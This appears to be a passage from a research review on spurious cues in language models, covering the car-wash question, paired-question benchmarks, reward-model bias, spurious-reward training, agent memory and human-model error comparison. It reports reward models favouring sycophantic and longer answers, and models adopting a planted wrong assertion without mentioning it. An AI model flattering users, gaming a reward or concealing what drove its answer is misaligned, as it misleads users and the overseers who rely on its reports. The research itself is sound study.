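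Some of the original errors are hard to blame on ambiguous wording. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now, adding that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The supplies cost $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, last year's price. The kiwi problem is less clear. The small kiwis should still be counted, but a student who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might subtract them too. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and adults worse at solving problems, but neither they nor Mirzadeh's team gave their own problems to people.

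### Should you walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to get their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. For most errands, such a short distance is a good reason to walk, but here the car has to be at the car wash, so the usual answer is wrong. In this example, the distance is the cue, and the core feature is what has to get to the car wash.

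The answer in a viral screenshot could be a fluke, so for *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post by the AI company Opper, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model ten times. Five of the 53 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, correctly chose "drive" every time, while 33 never did. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Some right answers had nothing to do with the car. In an earlier round, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It gave much the same reasons in the ten later runs but recommended walking each time.

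The polling company Rapidata gave the same two options to 10,000 people, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, but the mistake was clearly not rare among people. The number of models that were always wrong stands out.

Whether a model takes the car into account can also depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered the bare question correctly, but it succeeded 85% of the time when the prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result first. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that a prompt of this kind worked in all 100 trials on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in at most 30% of trials when it was part of a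 longer prompt like those in commercial products.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

A model that says "drive" may have considered where the car needs to be, or it may simply favor driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separated these possibilities by changing the distance. They measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking:

s(d) = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

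Here d is the distance, and s is positive when the model's output favors walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, s should be positive at short distances and negative at long ones. For the car wash, s should be negative at every distance, since the car has to be there.

The two curves had nearly the same shape in every model. The car wash lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The models treated the purpose of the trip only as one consideration to weigh against the distance. Six of the seven began with such a strong preference for walking that they switched to driving only at some distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

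The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It succeeded because its general preference for walking was weak, at only 0.9 even for coffee 10 meters away. Changing the errand to a car wash lowered this by about 2.5, to roughly −1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of driving. In Wunderlich's test, where the model also had to give its reasons, it chose "drive" only once in ten attempts.

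To test this more widely, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version of each pair, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small counterfactual edit removes that requirement (the core feature) but leaves the cue alone, for example by replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and Li and colleagues kept only the pairs where the edit reversed the preferred answer. They then asked ten models each question seven times.

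The table shows how often some of the models chose the option that the requirement calls for, such as driving. The last column is the difference between the two rates, which would be 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always chooses driving.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
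| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it often acted as if one still applied after the edit had removed it. All ten models made this second mistake more often than the first. A test with only questions like the original car wash question would not detect it, and a model could score well by learning a new shortcut, such as always choosing the more cautious option.

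The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep. Most of the models still scored well below them.

Questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. When the requirement applied, the ten models averaged 73% right answers on these questions and at least 92% on the other kinds. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues used model versions from July 2026, five months after the car-wash question had spread online, so some models may have learned its answer without learning to handle similar questions.

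### Noticing the problem and carrying on

A model can also identify an obstacle and then ignore it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 meters under water. Each request includes numbers that make it look like a calculation problem. A correct answer must point out the obstacle and must not give a plan that ignores it.

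Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 55% of its answers correct, compared with 46% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote and selected the requests until a strong model failed on them. The researchers also don't report results for people.

GLM-5.1 recognized the obstacle but carried out the task anyway in 44% of cases. When Wu and colleagues later asked about the same facts without the distracting task, models that had failed could often state them, so missing knowledge can't explain all of the errors. Some may come from a habit of complying with requests rather than from being misled by a number.

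### Misleading sentences in medical questions

An AI system used in a hospital may receive notes, search results and remarks from the patient along with a question, and some of this material may be wrong. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) tested how one misleading sentence affects three reasoning models. They added the sentence after the answer options in 8,627 multiple-choice questions. It was either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct.

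The false assertion misled the models more often than the made-up claim did, although it gave no reasons. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in 21% of cases after the made-up claim and in 49% after the assertion. For a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figures were 63% and 73%. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 47% without any added sentence to 13% with the assertion.

Trusting the added sentence is sometimes reasonable. People who state the answer to a medical question are often right, and the models gave much less weight to some sources than to others. A false assertion from an authority made GPT-5.4 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option, compared with only 4 points for one from a patient. Linzmayer and Elhadad didn't test doctors, who might also defer to a confident colleague. Still, the models got many questions wrong that they would have answered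 correctly without the added sentence.

The models often didn't mention the false assertion in their replies. In a subset of 1,153 questions where the assertion had no stated source, GPT-5.4 didn't mention it in 87% of replies, and 61% of those replies chose the asserted option. GPT-5.4 therefore gave the asserted wrong answer without mentioning the assertion in about 53% of all cases (0.87 × 0.61). The corresponding figures for the two open models were 64% and 67%. A few of these answers would have been wrong anyway, since the models sometimes chose the same option without the assertion.

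The open models' written reasoning was more revealing and mentioned the misleading sentence in at least 81% of cases. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.4's full reasoning, so a doctor would see only its reply.

The misleading sentence could also influence the answer when the reasoning didn't mention it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 cases where the smaller model had chosen the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. They cut off its reasoning at different points, added the part before the cut to the same question with the misleading sentence removed, and had the model finish the reasoning 30 times from each point. If the model still tended toward the wrong answer, the influence must have been in the reasoning it had already written. With made-up evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through the reasoning. With a bare assertion,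 this happened nearly three quarters of the way through. There was no comparison with ordinary reasoning, so the second result may be partly because models often settle on an answer late.

### When the test has its own shortcut

Generating new problems by computer may not be enough to prevent contamination, even though no model can have memorized a problem that did not exist during its training. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It studies CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely.

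If 40% of untreated patients recover and 60% of treated patients do, that doesn't prove the treatment works, because healthier patients may be more likely to get it. CLadder questions describe what influences what so that such possibilities can be taken into account. But many of the questions could be answered correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asked about an increase or a decrease. A simple classifier that used only surface features like these got 87% of the answers right, about as many as current language models.

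Language models can learn such patterns quickly. Clarke and colleagues started with four open models that had probably not been trained on CLadder and that scored between 52% and 64% on it. After training on 2,000 generated questions, all four scored over 80% on new ones, and after training on 16,000, they scored over 94%. CLadder questions have been copied widely online, so newer models may well have had similar training. Their scores have risen steadily since 2023, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the rise comes from better reasoning and how much from exposure to the generator's patterns.

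When Clarke and colleagues removed the description of what influences what from CLadder questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Like the hypothesis-only tests, these results show that a shortcut is available, but they don't show that the models rely on it when they have the full question. When the description is missing, comparing the two probabilities is a sensible way to guess, and on CLadder that guess is often correct.

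Other results are harder to explain away. When Clarke and colleagues removed the word "hard" from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2's accuracy over 100 attempts fell from 100% to about zero. Leading models also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a separate test of causal reasoning. The simple classifier, trained only on surface features of CLadder, scored 79% on CounterBench, so surface features seem to predict the answers there too. The language models were evidently not relying on those features, and it is unclear what they had learned instead.

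Grading can introduce errors too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions and told it which hidden requirement each pair was about. When the edit had removed the requirement, it marked 95 of 96 right answers wrong. When it was given only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes. For generated tests, Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the generator secret or, if that isn't possible, comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same public data.

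## Can fine-tuning, rewards and stored examples add new spurious cues?

Models can pick up new spurious cues after pretraining. Four models probably did so when researchers trained them on generated questions about cause and effect. Developers can introduce such cues through the examples they train a model on or the answers they reward, and users can introduce them through examples in a prompt. An AI system that keeps records of its own work can also pick up cues from those records.

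### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller collection of examples, chosen for a particular purpose. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** makes a good example answer more probable, token by token, as pretraining does with ordinary text.
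- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- **Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** uses single answers labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

They trained three Llama models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, on data with a planted pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Some patterns were unnecessary words or dates that appeared only in the good answers. Others restricted what the right answer could be. For example, one pattern kept the answers to math problems between 1 and 5, so a problem about baseball cards ended with an instruction to divide the result by 20.

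The table shows the models' average accuracy on a wider range of questions, first when 10% of the training examples contained the pattern and then when 90% did.

| Planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: a particular word in good solutions | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Math: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
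| Questions about a document: a date in good answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: answer never near the start | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a document: good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

The extra words and dates made almost no difference. The largest drop came from the "no answer" pattern, which a model can follow without reading the question.

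Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task, since DPO and KTO did better on math and supervised fine-tuning did better on documents. But most of these differences were already there when only 10% of the examples had the spurious cue, so they probably reflect how well each method teaches the task more than how well it resists the cue. DPO's performance changed the least of any method in the table when that share rose from 10% to 90%.

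The small effect of the extra words doesn't prove that the models ignored them. The words were in the answers, and an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct. Supervised fine-tuning also uses only the good answers, so the model gets no evidence that the bad ones lack the date.

### A date in a movie review

A cue in the input can have a much stronger effect. Mateos Salles studied this in a Brown University thesis on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA keeps a model's original connection strengths fixed and learns a small correction to them. If the strengths form a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the simplest correction multiplies one column by one row, so training sets only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The correction's rank is the number of column-and-row pairs it uses.

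*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) trained a model on two classes of movie reviews, with a randomly placed date in every review of one class. When all 25,000 test reviews contained a date, the model assigned 98% of them to that class. When the other class had the dates in training instead, the model assigned 99% of the test reviews to that other class. A model trained without the dates divided the reviews 56% to 44%.

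The date predicted the correct label for every training review, so this result is unsurprising. Mateos Salles also tried weaker correlations, adding the cue to only half of the reviews in one class. A light dose added a single token to a review, and a heavy dose added tokens equal to 10% of its length. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate a model with 335 million parameters was on test reviews with the cue than on those without it.

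| Cue | Light dose, rank 1 | Light dose, rank 64 | Heavy dose, rank 1 | Heavy dose, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.7 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| HTML tags | 0.7 | 2.8 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Dates | 4.2 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 4.0 |

When the dose of a cue was heavy, a higher rank made the model rely on it less, whichever cue it was. When the dose was light, a higher rank made the model rely more on country names and HTML tags, but not on dates. Mateos Salles suggests that even a rank-1 correction can store a simple cue, while learning the content of the reviews takes more capacity. This would explain why extra capacity helps when the dose is heavy, but it explains less clearly why it hurts when the dose is light.

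The size of the effect also varied by model. With a heavy dose, the gap was less than 1 point for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 12 points for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Such cues could easily get into real training data by accident, since text collected from the web often contains leftover HTML.

### When raters prefer longer answers

Many useful qualities of an answer, such as clarity, are hard for a program to check, so developers ask people or another language model to choose the better of two answers. They use these choices to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

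Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

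The data contain the raters' choices but not their reasons. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The best fit then scores the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. This describes the raters accurately, but the language model can now raise its score by writing more. If every extra paragraph adds 0.4 points, three add 1.2, which is enough to outweigh a difference in quality that would lead raters to choose the better answer 73% of the time.

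Training on raters' choices between answers seems to add spurious cues in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that raters choose longer answers disproportionately often, and that training on these choices greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) cites earlier work that found widespread preferences for lists, emojis and other stylistic features in models trained on such choices.

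Reward models can also favor answers that agree with the user, a bias called sycophancy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested for this by adding a suggested answer to the user's message and checking whether a reward model still preferred the correct reply. The suggestion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which separated agreement (the cue) from correctness (the core feature). All five reward models showed statistically significant sycophancy, although the four newer ones did much better than the older one.

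A reward model may favor sycophantic answers even when the rater is told to avoid sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these comparisons, with a separate weight for each kind of behavior. The weight for sycophancy was positive, so more sycophantic answers got higher scores.

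Some questions need a long answer, so length is sometimes a valid cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 study that tested two methods of weakening the link between length and reward. The methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favored the longer answer.

These cues come from human judgment. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a finding that one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer is whether it matches the user's beliefs. A chatbot that flatters its users may therefore be using a shortcut, though flattery is not a characteristically non-human error.

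### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer, so developers don't need a reward model. In a common method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with much worse rewards in place of the correct ones. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, solved 49.4% of the problems.

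| Which answers got the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues call a reward "spurious" when it is a poor guide to correctness, whereas elsewhere the word describes a link between a feature of the input and the right answer. Random rewards have no real correlation with anything, so they can't systematically teach a model to associate a certain word with the right answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. The improvement must therefore depend on something the model could already do.

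Shao and colleagues found one such ability, writing Python code, in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before the extra training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any extra training. The same opening lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that does it well.

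It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. With a relative limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% only to 1.2%. They argue that this favors whatever the model already tends to write.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their experiments with the same Qwen model, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. Shao and colleagues saw no such improvement in their main runs without the limit, but accuracy in other runs rose or fell by chance.

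### Does it depend on the model family?

Shao and colleagues found that the poor rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen's training data contained the benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none.

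Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that the poor rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorized answers on MATH-500.

However, random rewards have also helped a model outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues got similar gains with a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers. In one run, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. They argue that stronger models benefit more because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers. But they also mention signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and the stronger model that taught it, so this result doesn't rule out memorization.

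Mao and colleagues used newly generated math problems, so their results are better evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. They studied versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. At the end of the main pretraining stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. Shortly into the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

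Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. Across 12 versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards also varied, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, regardless of which version had written the answers. The gain therefore depends partly on what a model has already learned, which can differ within a model family as well as between families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes the explanation as unsettled and warns that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

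Rewarding a surface feature can quickly make it a habit, although random rewards don't add a cue. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every answer containing the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers after 20 training steps. This happened to help with math, but the reward didn't depend on whether the answers were correct.

### Examples in a prompt

A prompt can create a shortcut without any training. Users often give a model a few solved examples before their own question, and the model continues the pattern, which is called in-context learning. The examples change which tokens are likely to come next, but not the model's connection strengths.

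Suppose a prompt contains three positive reviews about pizza and three negative ones about sushi. The rule "pizza means positive" fits all six examples, and so does a rule based on the reviewers' opinions. A model that follows the first rule will label "The pizza was greasy" as positive.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, lists cues such as particular words, writing styles and kinds of things, for example cities that appear only in negative examples. The labels can also mislead a model. It is more likely to answer "A" if most of the examples have that answer, and more likely to repeat an answer from near the end of the prompt. In one study that the survey describes, changing only the order of the examples moved a model's performance from almost the best then known to random guessing.

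Some of the studies found that larger models were more susceptible, possibly because they learn more from the examples. All of this work dates from 2024 or earlier, so it may not apply to current models.

A planted cue doesn't always work. Mateos Salles tested Phi-3.5-vision, a model that handles both images and text, by giving it example images with a different colored patch for each category and a planted word in their captions. A matching patch on a new image should have helped if the model had learned what the patches meant. Accuracy tended to be lower with the patch than without it, so the patch seems to have distracted the model instead of giving it a shortcut.

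### An agent's memory

A cue in a prompt normally has no effect on later conversations, but it can if it is stored. Some AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, store records of past tasks and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies how these records can mislead an agent.

In one of its examples, an agent does simulated household chores. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves old records that mention a microwave, and the right action is often to go to the microwave. The type of task is a confounder, as in the restaurant reviews, because it explains both the mention of a microwave and the right action. But the agent can learn to go to the microwave whenever a record mentions one.

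Confounding is harder to detect when the agent has no record of the common cause, such as a user's unstated preference. Choosing what to store can also create a misleading pattern. If an agent keeps records only of tasks that were unusual or successful, all the ordinary tasks in its memory will be successes, so unusual tasks will look riskier than they are.

The researchers built tests for all three problems and tried four memory systems with three language models. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B on household chores. The last three columns show how often the model's reasoning followed the misleading pattern.

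| Memory system | Accuracy on the original tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system tested made the agent better at its original tasks but much more likely to follow a misleading pattern. These systems retrieve records by their association with the current task, so they find helpful and misleading ones the same way. The rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tests to trigger it. Some increase was inevitable, since an agent without a memory has no stored records to mislead it.

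An agent can also store its own mistakes and rely on them in later decisions. If it wrongly goes to the microwave because an old record mentions one, it may store a new record that also mentions the microwave. The researchers found that a single misleading record could make several later decisions less accurate, although the agent sometimes partly recovered.

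## Do models and people make the same mistakes?

Finding the cue behind a model's error can explain why the model made it, but doesn't show whether people would have made it too. Comparing scores doesn't show this either. A person and a model that both get 80 out of 100 questions right may have missed the same 20 questions or completely different ones. Even when both miss a question, they may give different wrong answers.

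### Measuring shared failures

Suppose two solvers each get 80 of 100 questions right, and 10 of the 20 questions that each one misses are the same.

| | Second solver right | Second solver wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First solver right | 70 | 10 |
| First solver wrong | 10 | 10 |

Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If their failures were unrelated, both would be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Error consistency compares the two numbers, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

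κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It would be 1 if the solvers shared all 20 failures, 0 if they shared only the 4 expected by chance, and −0.25 if they shared none.

The measure comes from vision research, where *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare image-recognition networks with people, and people with one another. The comparison between people is needed as a baseline because people don't all fail on the same items. A κ of 0.375 between a model and a person would be low if two people typically reached 0.7, but as high as anyone could expect if 0.375 were also typical between two people.

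*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) applied this human ceiling to 45 vision models that had to recognize objects from filled-in silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people who did the same task. Only four of those 34, including Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the ceiling, so higher accuracy didn't guarantee more humanlike errors.

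The ceiling also depends on how researchers test people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked people questions about images under different viewing conditions. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 67% of the time, while those who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time. Agreement between one participant and the majority of the others (κ) rose from 0.37 to 0.63. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, and 6 beat those who had the question first and unlimited time. A claim that a model does better than people, or fails differently from them, therefore means little without details of how the people were tested.

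Another limitation of error consistency is that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their alternative, CAPA, counts only identical answers as agreement and can also take into account the probability a model gives to each option.

With four options per question, two unrelated solvers who are both wrong would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. The expected agreement in the example is then 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the two solvers gave the same wrong answer to all 10 questions they both missed, the score would be about 0.42. If they gave different wrong answers to all 10, it would be about 0.13. Ordinary error consistency is 0.375 in both cases.

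### Reconstructing wrong answers to grid puzzles

Researchers can learn more from an error when the solver constructs an answer instead of choosing one. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied errors on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives usually two to five examples of a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

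In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. People's most frequent wrong answer fits a simpler rule, in which the rightmost shape turns red, but that rule works only for the first two examples and not for the third. The people who gave this answer seem to have taken a shortcut by using position, the cue, instead of rarity, the core feature.

The human answers came from more than 1,700 participants and covered 800 puzzles. LeGris and colleagues removed probable slips, such as large grids with only one or two wrong cells, and answers that copied a grid from the puzzle. This left 6,261 different wrong grids. They also ran two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, ten times on each of 400 puzzles. They used GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which made four configurations in all.

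To reconstruct an error, they started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They gave this program and a wrong answer to a language model, which suggested changes to at most eight lines. They ran every changed program and kept those that produced the wrong answer, allowing one or two mismatched cells in larger grids. Each remaining program is a possible explanation of the answer, but it doesn't prove that the solver followed the program's rule. Many wrong answers had more than one such explanation.

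The method reconstructed 49% of people's wrong attempts and between 51% and 63% of those from each model configuration. The rest may come from more complicated rules or from no consistent rule at all. The method could replace lines but not add any, so it probably missed many errors in which the solver made the rule too complicated. Any similarity between people and models applies only to errors close to the right rule, and the strangest model errors may be among those the method missed.

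### What people and models had in common

Both people and models tended to simplify the rule. Editing a program can shorten it regardless of the purpose, so for comparison LeGris and colleagues also had the language model edit programs to reproduce correct answers. On the puzzles with programs written by a person, the edited programs were 19% shorter than the originals when they reproduced people's wrong answers and 5% shorter when they reproduced correct ones.

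People and models also both settled for rules that fit only some of the examples. About 21% of the reconstructed human errors followed such a rule. Another 2% followed a rule that fitted every example but gave a different answer for the new grid, so these may not have been mistakes in reasoning. People's partial rules were more likely to fit the first examples than the last ones. People may have stopped checking early, but puzzle designers may also tend to put the simplest examples first. Among the models, only GPT-OSS at high effort showed the same pattern.

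These human percentages cover all the puzzles, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' results. A strong model fails on fewer puzzles than people do, and the puzzles it fails on may lead to particular kinds of error. LeGris and colleagues therefore compared kinds of error only on the 56 puzzles for which they had reconstructed at least one human error and at least one error from each of the four configurations. On those puzzles, people and all four configurations most often erred by basing a decision on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity.

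The table gives the models' results. All the figures except the share of puzzles solved come from the 56 common puzzles. The third column shows how much more the programs shrank, in percentage points, when they had to reproduce wrong answers instead of correct ones.

| Model and effort | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening | Errors based on the wrong feature | Score for telling model errors from human ones |
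|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 | 63.7% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72.3% | 18.6 | 61.6% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51.0% | 23.3 | 49.1% | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25.0% | 29.3 | 42.6% | 0.74–0.77 |

The last column shows how well three classifiers could tell model errors from human ones, based on the operations that the reconstructed programs had added or lost. Each score is the probability that the classifier picks out the model's error when given one model error and one human error from the same puzzle. Guessing would score 0.5.

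The classifiers did only modestly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.69 when LeGris and colleagues pooled all the model errors. People solved about 60% of puzzles on a single attempt, and for the two configurations that were more accurate than that, the scores were not reliably better than guessing. This fits the idea that stronger models make errors more like people's, but the classifiers also had fewer errors to learn from, with 197 for Qwen compared with 991 for GPT-OSS at low effort. A more detailed description of the programs might also reveal differences that these classifiers missed.

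The observed differences between model and human errors were small. Arithmetic operations such as doubling a number appeared in 10% to 16% of each configuration's errors but about 5% of human errors. People more often skipped a single step of drawing or coloring.

### Different puzzles were hard

People and models differed more clearly in which puzzles were hard for them. Across all 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each model configuration was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of model configurations.

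Three of the four configurations are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, which probably explains some of the high correlations. But even the two least similar configurations agreed more with each other than either did with people.

Part of the gap may be due to the format, because the models received the grids as text and people saw colored squares. A pattern that is obvious in color may be hard to notice in rows of numbers. Chance variation in the human success rates would also lower their correlation with anything else. The result therefore doesn't necessarily show that models and people reason differently. The gap still matters to someone using these models, since they normally receive such puzzles as text.

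### Choosing the wrong options that students choose

Multiple-choice tests make wrong answers easier to compare because everyone chooses from the same few options. For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 questions, each answered by at least 50 students, from six school and university subjects. Every question had one right option and three wrong ones, so a model that chose at random among the wrong options would pick the students' most popular wrong option a third of the time.

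The researchers tested ten Qwen and Llama models in two ways. In the first, a model saw all the options and chose a letter. When it was wrong, it picked the students' most popular wrong option 49% to 59% of the time. In the second, the model saw only the question, and the researchers calculated the probability it assigned to the wording of each option. They counted the most probable option as its answer. Wrong answers then matched the students' most popular wrong option 39% to 44% of the time, not far above chance. The models' errors therefore bore a moderate resemblance to the students', which depended heavily on the format.

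Students who get a question wrong don't all pick the most popular wrong option, so a model that picks it more often isn't always more like them. Liu and colleagues illustrate their measure with a question on which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. Of the students who get this question wrong, 46% (30/65) pick the most popular wrong option. If real questions are similar, a model that picks it 59% of the time when it's wrong favors the popular mistake more than students do.

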